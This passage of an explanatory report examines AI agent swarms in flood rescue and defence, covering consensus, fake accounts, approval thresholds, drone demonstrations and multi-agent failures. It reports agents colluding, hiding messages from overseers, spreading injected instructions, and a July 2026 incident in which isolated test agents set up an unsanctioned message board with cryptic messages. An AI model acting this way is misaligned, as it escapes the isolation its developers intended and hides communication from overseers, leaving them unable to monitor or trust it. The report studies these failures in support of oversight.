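Debate is a weak remedy. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each agent as adjusting its belief according to how many of its neighbours gave each answer. If the right answer has 60 per cent support, a randomly chosen neighbour will favour it 60 per cent of the time, so the expected support stays at 60 per cent after debate (mathematicians call this a martingale). Most of the gain usually credited to debate then comes from the vote at the end. In the research reviewed in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), debates between copies of one model also often fail to beat simple voting on the same budget.

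This result depends on every neighbour having equal influence, whether or not it is right. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts it with another theory, in which debate can beat voting under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows one way this can happen. If agents state how confident they are, and the confident ones are more often right, the debate will tend to move towards the right answer. If the confident agents are wrong, the debate could move away from it.

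Discussion also makes the agents' answers depend on one another. In the experiments in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the spread of the agents' scores typically fell by half or more over five rounds, and later rounds changed the average less and less. In one task, four agents rated job applicants. The researchers instructed one agent to follow ethnic stereotypes for two rounds, then removed the instruction. By then the bias had spread to the other agents, and it persisted. The same thing happened when the agents ran on a mix of models and when the researchers repeated the experiment with different random choices.

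Discussion among agents reviewing computer code cut the overall rate of security faults by up to half, although some types of fault became more common. An emergency service can keep this benefit by recording each agent's first answer before letting them communicate. Agreement among those first answers is better evidence than agreement after a debate, because by then the agents have partly copied one another.

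Neither method adds a witness, so if three completely different models read one post and agree on what it means, the chance that people are trapped is still about 9 per cent.

### Fabricated witnesses

Someone who wants to send the rescue boats to the wrong place can exploit this arithmetic by posting from twenty accounts. The accounts look like twenty witnesses, and provenance tracking will find twenty separate posts.

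The officer should allow for the chance that somebody invented all the posts. Suppose hoaxers would do this for one in a hundred buildings where nobody is trapped. The probability of seeing the posts when the claim is false is then at least 1 per cent. The probability of seeing them when it is true cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the likelihood ratio for the whole set is at most 100. If the chance that the claim is true starts at 1 per cent, the posts cannot raise it above about 50 per cent, however many accounts post them.

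*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy forum in *Science*, warns of this on a much larger scale. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue common goals while varying what they write, adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. This definition covers more than swarms in the strict sense, because it allows the agents to synchronise regularly with a central node.

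According to the article, one operator could run thousands of invented people. The agents could map a social network, find communities likely to be receptive and adopt their slang. Because they would post at different times and in different words, they could evade detectors that look for accounts that behave alike. They could also test millions of variations of a message, keep the most effective ones and stay in a community for years.

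The operator would fake agreement by planting the same story in communities that have little in common. Other accounts would then like the posts and join the conversation. People tend to judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so they may accept the story and repeat it in good faith. Their genuine posts make the false consensus even harder to trace.

Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which repeats articles across hundreds of web domains that few people visit. They infer that it is meant mainly for the software that gathers training text for language models. If they are right, agents could learn a false claim in training and then find it repeated on many websites. Reports from two companies' models might then seem to confirm each other when both models had learned the claim from the same network.

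### Evidence from real campaigns

Many of the article's warnings are conditional, and there was little evidence for complete swarms when it came out. *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (UBC News, January 2026), published by the university of one of the article's authors, said that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical".

Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), written by a member of the team behind the warning, describes fox8, a simpler network that he and his colleagues found on Twitter in 2023. More than a thousand accounts promoted cryptocurrency scams and replied to and shared one another's posts to gain attention. The team's detection software could not tell them from people. The researchers found them only because the operators had forgotten to delete messages in which ChatGPT refused a request.

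*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, a New York Times article from September 2026 (Frenkel, Tan and Volz), describes campaigns in which hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. American officials told the newspaper that this was one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence campaign. The Indian Express version, which has the same title, adds that the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and had nearly 80,000 followers. Two other campaigns were traced to Israeli companies. One of these, IntelEye, said it had been testing the safety of AI models and did not run influence campaigns.

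These reports are good reason to think that agents can now run much of a campaign with little help, but they do not show that the swarms described in *Science* exist. The officials were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their account, and Frenkel and colleagues call the campaigns crude. In October, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026), by a largely different team, still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. The paper distinguishes such swarms from people using AI to write posts and from centrally managed networks of fake people. The reported campaigns may fall somewhere in between.

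Evidence of an effect on public opinion is even weaker. Following an account does not show that someone was persuaded by it, and some followers may be fake accounts themselves. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the question as open. The Science article cites research on Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article argues that people ran that campaign, with limits on cost and speed that AI could remove. This is plausible, but it is an argument about what could happen.

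Evidence is also lacking partly because researchers, according to Salon, have lost the platform data they would need to detect such campaigns. And a false cluster of posts can mislead intelligence work without persuading the public. It only has to reach the agents that read the posts and look like several witnesses, which is much easier than changing an election.

### Defences and their costs

Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously look for unusual coordination between accounts, under public audit, and test their detectors against simulated swarms. Users could choose to see warning labels or hide suspicious posts. They also call for data access for researchers, an international observatory to share evidence, and rules that stop platforms and sellers of fake engagement from profiting. They are more cautious about official agents that reply with labelled counter-messages,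 because a government could use them to suppress dissent.

Detectors look at how accounts behave, so nobody has to judge whether the posts are true. But genuine witnesses can behave alike. After a flood, dozens of neighbours may join a platform on the same morning and post about the same roof. Suppose, as an illustration, that 60 of the 6,000 flood posts are fake, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of the genuine ones. It would flag 57 fake posts and about 119 genuine ones, so about two thirds of the flagged posts would be genuine. The same problem arises whenever fakes are rare.

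False accusations also do political harm. As the article acknowledges, people can discredit an opponent by calling them a bot, and some operators may welcome exposure because it makes people doubt one another. In the flood, the reading agents should therefore keep a flagged post but give it a lower likelihood ratio and look for other evidence.

Identity checks would make it more expensive to create thousands of fake accounts. But millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Real-name rules could also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people prove that they are real while posting anonymously, repeating the check periodically and charging a symbolic fee. These measures would reduce the harm, but a fee or a repeated check could still exclude some of the people the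 rescue service most needs to hear from, such as someone on a roof with a borrowed phone and a new account.

The service should therefore accept posts from unverified accounts, but also seek evidence that an operator cannot produce by opening more accounts. If a drone photograph had the same likelihood ratio as one post, it would raise the chance that people are trapped from 9 to 50 per cent.

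## Deciding which responses the system may take

A 9 per cent chance that people are trapped is enough to justify taking another photograph, but perhaps not enough to justify sending the only rescue helicopter. Whether a response is justified depends on how much harm it would do if it turned out to be wrong, and how much of that harm someone could undo.

| Response | Harm if it is wrong | What someone can undo |
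|---|---|---|
| Alert | The officer loses a minute | Almost everything, though frequent false alerts teach people to ignore them |
| Second look | A drone loses a few minutes of searching | The drone can return to its route |
| Isolating a computer | Its user cannot work | The connection, but not the work or calls missed meanwhile |
| Sending help | A crew is absent from somewhere else | The crew can turn back, but the time is gone |
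| Using force | People die or suffer injuries | Nothing |

In *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms*, Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi (2026) propose a control system for groups of drones and ground robots based on the same idea. They add stronger safeguards at each step from interpreting sensor data to moving a machine, because decisions become harder to reverse and mistakes become more serious. They illustrate the design with a coastal surveillance case but have not tested it in the field.

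### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that people are trapped. If the officer sends the helicopter and nobody is trapped, the false alarm causes a loss F. If the officer does not send it and people are trapped, the miss causes a loss M. A correct decision causes no additional loss.

average cost of sending = (1 − p) × F

average cost of not sending = p × M

Sending is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

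p > F ÷ (F + M)

Suppose diverting the only helicopter wrongly does 1 unit of harm, and failing to send it when people need it does 4. The threshold for sending it is then a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20 per cent, that people need it.

| Evidence | Chance that people are trapped | Average cost of sending | Average cost of not sending | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 9% | 0.91 | 0.36 | Do not send |
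| Three independent reports | 91% | 0.09 | 3.64 | Send |

The officer can also ask a drone to photograph a building before deciding. Suppose photographs are as reliable as posts, so they show people at half of the buildings where someone is trapped and wrongly show people at one in twenty of the others. Out of 1,000 buildings with one report each, about 92 have people trapped. With a loss of 4 for each of these that the helicopter misses and 1 for each unneeded trip, never sending it gives a total loss of 4 × 92, or 368. If the officer sends it only where a photograph shows people, it goes to 46 of the 92 and to about 45 buildings where nobody needs help. The total loss falls to 4 × 46 + 45, or 229. Each photograph therefore reduces the loss by about 0.14 on average, and is worth taking if the drone's detour adds less than that.

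A second look is useful only if its result could change the decision. When the probability is 91 per cent, a photograph would not help, because even if it showed nobody, the probability would fall only to 84 per cent and the officer should still send the helicopter.

### Irreversible acts and disputed costs

If someone can reverse a wrong act quickly, F includes only the harm done before they notice. The threshold is higher for an act nobody can reverse, because F then includes all of the harm. Suppose a commander considers killing the wrong people 99 times as bad as letting a real target go. The threshold is then 99 ÷ 100, or 99 per cent. Three independent reports as strong as those in the flood example would not reach it, and four would only just reach it.

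The calculation is also least reliable at such high thresholds, because reports that seem independent may share errors. Someone who treated the nine models in Kohli's test as independent would be nearly certain of their unanimous answers, which were wrong one time in eleven. After an irreversible act, the system also can't use better evidence that arrives a minute later.

Inaction can also have irreversible effects. If people drown while the officer waits for a photograph, M is very large and the threshold falls, so a rescue service should act on much weaker evidence than an armed force.

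People who agree on the probability may still disagree on how much harm each error does. Sensors cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give each person's risk. One planner might rate the harm of a miss at 4. Another, thinking of families with small children, might rate it at 12, which lowers the threshold to 7.7 per cent and sends the helicopter after a single report. A third might keep the miss at 4 but raise the harm of a wrong diversion from 1 to 4 because six other calls are waiting, which raises the threshold to 50 per cent.

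The officer does not need to know exactly how bad each error would be. Sending the helicopter at 9 per cent makes sense only if a miss is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm, and holding it back at 91 per cent makes sense only if a false alarm is at least ten times as bad as a miss. Anyone whose ratio lies between these limits will hold the helicopter back at 9 per cent and send it at 91 per cent. The service should therefore agree before the flood on roughly how much worse one error is than the other, write down that ratio and the reasons for it, and say who may change it during the day.

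### Cutting off computers automatically

In cyber defence, the argument for automatic action is speed. The agents in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign often made several requests a second. At two a second, they would make 120 requests while a person spent one minute deciding whether to isolate a computer.

Suppose the emergency service belongs to a regional authority with 5,000 computers, and an intruder controls five of them. A detector flags all five, along with 1 per cent of the rest, or about 50. The chance that the intruder controls a given flagged computer is then 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent.

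For an ordinary laptop, missing an intruder might do 50 times as much harm as a wrong isolation, because the intruder could spread to other machines. The threshold for isolating the laptop is about 2 per cent, so the software should isolate it at once. For the server that dispatches rescue crews, a wrong isolation might be as harmful as a miss. The threshold is 50 per cent, and the software should call a person. Reconnecting the server may take only a minute, but nobody can go back and answer the emergency calls it missed while offline.

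Attackers can also exploit automatic responses by making the dispatch server look infected, so that the service's own defences switch it off. The service therefore needs a list of machines that software may never isolate by itself and a limit on how many others it may isolate in an hour. It should also reconnect an isolated laptop after a set time unless someone confirms the intrusion.

There is little public evidence that such systems work. The Congressional Research Service report on defensive agents and the 2009 demonstration of a swarm-based program support the claim that software can respond to an intrusion quickly. A buyer also needs to know how often the software isolates healthy machines, which a fast response in a demonstration doesn't show. To find out, the buyer can run the software for a month without letting it act, and have analysts check each isolation it would have made.

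### Three forms of approval

A service can put a person in control of a response in three main ways.

When each act needs approval, the system proposes it and waits for an officer to decide. If the officer is busy, nothing happens. This suits acts that are hard to undo, provided that waiting does less harm than a mistake would.

When an officer supervises with a veto, the system announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the officer objects in time. If the officer is too busy to respond, the system still acts. This arrangement suits actions that are urgent and fairly easy to reverse, such as sending a boat that can turn back.

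Under whole-mission approval, the officer approves a plan once and the system carries it out without asking again. For example, the officer might allow the drones to search the eastern villages for an hour and drop lower wherever they detect people. This takes the least time, but the officer is approving actions in situations that nobody has seen yet. The approval therefore needs limits on place, time and type of action, and a condition that ends the mission early.

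"Human in the loop" usually means that a person approves each act beforehand, and "human on the loop" that a person supervises and can veto acts. Companies don't use the phrases consistently in product descriptions, so a buyer learns more by asking what the system does if the person doesn't respond for five minutes.

The buyer should also ask who or what gives the approval. In Borghoff and colleagues' design, a mission can start only when the software has both enough evidence and an authorisation. Each piece of evidence has an expiry time, so old reports cannot trigger a new mission. But the authorisation comes from "supervisor agents" and can represent either a person's decision or a policy written in advance, so an authorisation step in a diagram does not prove that a person will approve anything.

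The same design has a safeguard that does not depend on approval. Simple circuits between each vehicle's controller and its motors limit or block dangerous commands. One circuit makes a drone land or cuts its power if a particular radio signal stops arriving. An attacker who takes over the software cannot remove these limits. The circuits can stop a drone from flying into a wall, but they cannot check whether it is flying to the right building.

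### The officer's workload

Approving each act in advance soon becomes impossible in a large group. If each of the thirty flood agents makes three requests an hour, and each request takes the officer one minute, the officer has ninety minutes of work every hour.

The officer can review only sixty of the ninety requests that arrive each hour. If every act needs the officer's approval, thirty requests are waiting after one hour, and a new one waits half an hour for an answer. After two hours, a new request waits an hour. If the system may instead act unless the officer vetoes it, about thirty acts an hour go ahead without anyone having looked at them.

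If each request takes one minute, twenty agents would fill an officer's whole hour. An officer who also has to talk to crews and think about the wider situation might spend half the time on requests, and could then handle ten agents. A second officer helps, but each then needs to know what the other has approved.

The better remedy is to reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Several agents may request a boat to the same block of flats, and software can combine their requests. The service can also let agents take a second look without asking for approval. The number of machines matters much less than the number of decisions they pass to a person, and the largest field exercises taught mainly the same lesson.

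### One person and a hundred robots

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) was a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. It held six field exercises at army training sites built to resemble towns. Its goal was to launch 250 drones and ground vehicles from a small area, where they could easily block one another (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*).

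Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two trained commanders worked in shifts, each supervising the vehicles alone. The commander wore a virtual reality headset showing a three-dimensional model of the town, and could start a prepared plan or choose a tactic, such as surveying a building. A central program called the dispatcher could then select nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and the vehicles found their own routes. Fresh drones could automatically replace those with low batteries. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to an American football quarterback choosing a play. Because the commander and dispatcher directed so much of the work centrally, the system was closer to a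 team under an orchestrator than to a swarm in the strict sense.

An algorithm used data from sensors on the commanders to estimate their mental, physical, speech and hearing workload, and a model estimated their visual workload. The algorithm classified 3.2 per cent of 12,181 estimates as overload. The commanders often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions.

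This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred machines by choosing plays, but weaker evidence about judgement. Only two commanders took part, both from the team that built the system, and three members of that team wrote the study. Printed tags stood in for bystanders, enemies and explosives, which made them easy for the drones to recognise. The 3.2 per cent measures strain, not mistakes. It would come to less than six minutes of a three-hour shift, though those may be the minutes that matter most. According to ZME Science, overload often came less from the number of robots than from having to devise new tactics or reconsider who was doing what.

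A second OFFSET team tested its own system at five urban sites over four years. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes the team's part in the final exercise, which was designed to test whether the system could let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

Earlier predictions were much more cautious. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, mentions a 2007 study that put the limit at five vehicles even with perfect automation. In a 2022 British Army trial, one operator controlled four drones when giving each its own tasks, or six when they flew autonomous missions. These figures are compatible with the OFFSET result because the operators were making different decisions.

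### Newer trials of workload

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how changes in the size of a drone group affect the people watching it. Thirty-four people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through, and had to name its colour. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but after a small decrease people still tended to feel the strain of the larger group. Accuracy fell when the group grew by eight or more. The results suggest that an officer who takes over a colleague's agents should receive them a few at a time, but the participants were members of the public doing a simple task online, so the findings may not hold for trained officers.

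Giving people higher-level commands seems to reduce their workload. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), 24 people guided a group of robots either by remote control or through an interface with ready-made manoeuvres. Their average workload score on a 21-point scale was 11.87 with remote control and 9.66 with the manoeuvres. When using the manoeuvres, they still had to watch the group's shape and decide when to switch commands.

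*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a trial in which 18 volunteers, 15 of them non-specialists, directed a group of robots through a language model. They felt less pressure when the robots completed a plan without help, and more when a plan failed and they had to return to the model. This fits the OFFSET experience. A service should plan staffing for the moments when things go wrong, because the average workload over a shift doesn't show them.

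The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes a June exercise on Salisbury Plain in which Australian, American and British soldiers programmed groups of drones that divided up an area and picked out targets by themselves.

### Who decided what in three demonstrations

Three weapons demonstrations from 2026 show how much the words "autonomous" and "human control" can cover.

Scout AI (2026), an American defence company, announced in February that its software had run a mission with a ground vehicle and several drones in California. A commander stated the goal, the software wrote a plan, and the commander approved it. The software then assigned tasks to each machine and changed those tasks as the situation developed. The company says this keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision".

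Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* appears to describe the same test. A large language model delegated the work to smaller models on the vehicles, and a drone destroyed an unarmed truck with an explosive charge. Software gave the final clearance, and no person intervened in real time. The two accounts are compatible if the commander approved the whole mission but not the strike itself. The company expected the system to need at least another year before it was ready to deploy.

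A consortium led by the company Applied Intuition UK held the British demonstration in Wales on 28 April 2026. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which relays a report in The Telegraph, two of the eight drones scouted ahead while the others tracked targets representing an armoured column. An operator then authorised a simulated bombing. Janes' *Applied Intuition UK progresses UAV swarming effort to boost British combat mass* (2026) adds that each drone had its own safety pilot, which the company says would not happen in a real operation. The demonstration therefore tested whether the software could coordinate drones, but could not show that one person can safely look after eight.

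The Swedish test reached a wide audience in September 2026 but took place the previous winter. It used a single drone, not a group. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked the possible targets, flew to an armoured engineering vehicle and dropped an explosive. The whole mission took less than 320 seconds.

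People had set the parameters of the drone's mission, including the type of vehicle to attack, and pressed a button to start it, although the drone needed "no human input" according to that article's headline. A pilot stood by to take over. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that the drone relied on a map drawn by people. The drone chose which object to strike within the area and category people had set.

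| Decision | Scout AI | British trial | Swedish drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Commander, who also approved the plan | Operators | People set the parameters and pressed start |
| Finding the target | Software | Software | Software |
| Permission to strike | Software | Operator | Software |
| Person standing by | Supervising operator | One pilot for each drone | One pilot |
| Strike | Real explosive | Simulated | Real explosive |

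A standby pilot can stop a strike only while the radio link works, and the Swedish drone was designed to finish its mission without a link. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the software company Scaleout, describes what seems to have been a separate test, in which a drone chose among targets using a weighted score and pursued them with no operator involved. If an enemy jams the link to such a drone, the pilot loses the veto and has in effect approved the whole mission in advance. A buyer who wants a veto has to decide what the drone does when the link fails, such as returning home or circling without attacking.

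All three demonstrations used targets that the organisers had put there, so they don't show how often the software would attack the wrong thing in a real town. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that on 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from this and other attacks and believe they can prove that AI selects the final target. Ukraine is a party to the war, so independent confirmation would matter.

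### When people approve everything

Human approval is not a safeguard if the person approves every proposal. People tend to stop checking a machine's proposals after accepting many correct ones, a habit that psychologists call automation bias.

The approval records will not show whether an officer reads the requests. Suppose 2 per cent of the flood agents' requests are wrong. An officer who approves every request without reading it will be right 98 per cent of the time, and a careful officer's record will look almost the same.

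Some evidence suggests that people can catch machines' mistakes when they have the time and the means. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in a DARPA contest to explore tunnels that had one supervisor for a fleet of robots and planned for very little human involvement. During the team's first contest, the supervisor noticed that robots were reporting objects in the wrong places or of the wrong type, and the team gave the supervisor more control. The people behind GTG-1002 also had to check what their agents claimed to have found. But in both cases the people had a strong interest in finding errors, and neither case shows what share they missed. Palmieri and colleagues found no test of human oversight among their studies of agentic systems.

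A service can measure how often an officer approves wrong requests by planting errors in an exercise. If it mixes 50 requests it knows are wrong with ordinary ones and the officer approves 20 of the 50, the officer misses 40 per cent of the errors. At that rate, if 2 per cent of real requests are wrong, about 0.8 per cent of all real requests would be wrong and still be approved. That may be acceptable for sending boats but would be appalling for using weapons.

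To make checking easier, the screen should show the original post or photograph beside the request. For serious decisions, the officer should record a judgement before seeing the agents' recommendation. This takes longer, which is another reason to send the officer fewer requests.

### Permissions for the flood

The flood service could set its permissions as follows. The costs are illustrations, and the service would have to agree on its own.

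| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone takes a second look | 1 | 49 | 2% | Whole mission, approved at the start |
| One of several boats sets off | 1 | 9 | 10% | Veto within two minutes |
| The only helicopter sets off | 1 | 4 | 20% | Approval each time |
| Software isolates the dispatch server | 1 | 1 | 50% | Approval each time |

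Suppose sixty of the ninety hourly requests are for second looks, twenty-four are for boats and six are for the helicopter. The officer no longer has to answer the requests for second looks. If each boat request takes one minute and each helicopter request takes three, the officer has 42 minutes of work an hour and can spend longer on the decisions that are hardest to reverse.

Requests will not arrive evenly, however. If a flood bank breaks and fifteen requests for boats come in together, the officer can check two before the time for a veto runs out. The other thirteen boats will leave unchecked, if the service has that many. The service has to decide in advance whether to accept this or hold some boats back until the officer has checked the requests.

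## How agents fail together, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

If thirteen boats leave before the duty officer can check them, each may have a good reason to go, but the rest of the flooded area will have no boat. Nobody could find this fault by examining a single request or agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether the people responsible want them to cooperate.

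### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Suppose a neighbouring county lends the flood service five drones that use the same digital map. The service's own drones mark a square after photographing it, but the borrowed drones mark it when they set off towards it. If a borrowed drone turns back with a low battery, the others will skip a square that has not been photographed. Testing each drone on its own would not reveal the fault, but comparing the map with the photographs would, because the map would show more ground searched than the cameras recorded.

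Hammond and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with two copies of GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model. They trained one on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The trained pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for untrained copies.

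Conflict occurs when agents have partly different goals and reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without harming the others. For example, police and fire service agents might share a satellite that can photograph twenty places an hour. If both services' agents mark every request as urgent, requests to photograph people stranded on roofs will wait behind routine checks. Both services would have done better if their agents had labelled requests accurately. A sign of this conflict is that the share of requests marked urgent rises while the number of emergencies stays the same. In tests by Piatti and colleagues, language models had to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

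Collusion is cooperation between agents that the people responsible for them don't want. Suppose the flood service uses one agent to write claims and another to check them, and rates both on how many claims reach the officer each hour. Both will score best if the checker passes everything. The officer would see fewer rejections, and could test for the problem by planting false claims and seeing whether the checker passes them.

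Agents can collude without being told to. After German petrol stations adopted automatic pricing software, margins rose by 28 per cent in places with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text when asked. In a test by Motwani and colleagues, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26 per cent of the time.

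A buyer needs to know which failure is occurring, because a remedy for one can worsen another. Better communication between agents usually reduces miscoordination, but it also gives colluding agents more ways to cooperate. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models improve, while conflict and collusion may get worse.

### Seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues also list seven overlapping conditions that can lead to these failures, though the list is not complete. The examples and signs below apply these conditions to intelligence work.

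| Risk factor | Example | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others don't | A collector knows that a report came by telephone, but the writer does not | Agents describe the same building differently |
| Network effects: the pattern of connections changes how the group behaves | Most agents come to rely on one agent's summaries | One agent's wording turns up in most reports |
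| Selection pressures: training or users' choices reward bad habits | Officers keep the agents whose reports sound most certain | Stated confidence rises but accuracy does not |
| Destabilising dynamics: agents react to one another's reactions | Two monitoring systems each raise their alert level because the other did | Activity grows with no new event outside |
| Commitment and trust: agents cannot rely on promises, or nobody can withdraw them | Software cuts off a network automatically after a false alarm | Nobody can cancel an order once its conditions are met |
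| Emergent agency: the group has abilities or goals that no member has | Separate tools for faces, addresses and travel together track a person | The group answers a question that nobody asked |
| Multi-agent security: the group gives attackers new ways in | A planted post contains an instruction, and one reading agent passes it to the rest | Several agents' odd actions trace back to one document |

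The evidence for these factors is uneven. In 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no group of advanced agents that had shown emergent agency, and they called their discussion of it quite speculative.

### How far an error travels

Error amplification, the comparison with a single agent's errors, does not show how one error spreads. That depends on how many further agents each error reaches. If an agent sends its findings to k others, and each accepts an error and passes it on with probability p, the average number of further agents is:

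R = k × p

Suppose each reading agent in the flood sends its findings to four others, and each recipient accepts a wrong address 20 per cent of the time. R is then 4 × 0.2, or 0.8. The first agent misleads 0.8 others on average, these mislead 0.64 more, and so on. The average total of agents with the wrong address, including the first, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or five.

If the agents accept wrong addresses 40 per cent of the time, R is 1.6 and each round of messages misleads more agents than the last. After four rounds, almost sixteen of the twenty agents would have the wrong address. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because some messages would go to agents that already had it.

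A cascade grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. An independent check that catches half of the errors would reduce R from 1.6 to 0.8, which would prevent far more than half of the damage. Sending each finding to two agents instead of four would also halve R. But copies of one model share mistakes, so the average R won't show how easily some errors get through.

A large number of agents gives little protection against a cascade. Hammond and colleagues describe a test by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image spread harmful instructions through as many as a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the group's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles at every step, it reaches a million in twenty steps.

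Facts can also disappear as they pass from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite asked it ten factual questions about each article. It answered about 96 per cent correctly at the start and under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. If every rewrite removed the same share of the remaining correct answers, that share was about 6 per cent, and four handovers would lose about a fifth of them. The model is old, and some of the styles, such as humour, lead to changes that the style of an intelligence report would not. But nobody had tried to mislead the model, and each rewrite could look reasonable by itself.

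### When automated systems answer each other

Escalation is a cascade that runs back and forth between two sides. Suppose two countries patrol a shared border with drones, and each side's software keeps 20 per cent more drones in the air than it counts on the other side. The sides take turns responding, one every 30 seconds. If one side starts with ten drones, the latest side to respond will have 62 in the air after five minutes and 383 after ten, if it owns that many. Although neither side intended more than a small lead, an officer who needs ten minutes to find out what is happening would be too late to prevent this build-up.

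If one country sends a times as many drones as it counts on the other side, and the other sends b times as many, the numbers are multiplied by a × b in each full exchange. They grow without limit if this product is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. One country can therefore stop the escalation by itself. If it sends only 80 per cent as many drones as it counts, while the other still sends 1.2 times as many, the product is 0.96 and both patrols slowly shrink.

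The best-known real example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes while trading programs reacted to prices that other programs had moved. Later studies concluded that the fastest programs made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. These programs traded so fast that people had little time to react.

People may also fail to use the time they have to override an automated system, so a short veto period may offer little protection. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile-defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. Only one side was automated, so this was not an escalating exchange.

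Evidence about language models in such situations comes from simulations. Rivera and colleagues had models control eight imaginary countries, and all five models tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start. The result does not show what a government would do with a model's advice. Hammond and colleagues point out that a reliable system might escalate less often than people do, because it could weigh more information and state its uncertainty accurately.

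Governments may also see an advantage in removing the person who could stop a false alarm, because a threat to retaliate deters an enemy more if nobody can call it off. The Soviet Union applied this logic in its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack disabled the leadership.

Hammond and colleagues suggest having software pause a system when its behaviour crosses set limits, much as trading stopped temporarily in 2010. For the border patrols, this could mean a maximum number of drones and a rule that software may not increase a patrol twice without a person's approval. Either country could adopt such a rule on its own.

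### How a request for help became a message board

The fullest independent account of the Hugging Face incident is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They drew much of their account from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, so words such as "believed" describe what the agents wrote.

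In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tests. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified fault and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into this way, which the tests' developers had not intended.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software through the same internal service. On the evening of 8 July, one agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed signs of the others on that service and found that it could leave short messages there. It posted a one-line request for ideas.

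Other agents found the request and quickly worked out how to answer it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board and had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Many messages were so short that an outsider could hardly understand them. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents understood one another's messages because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

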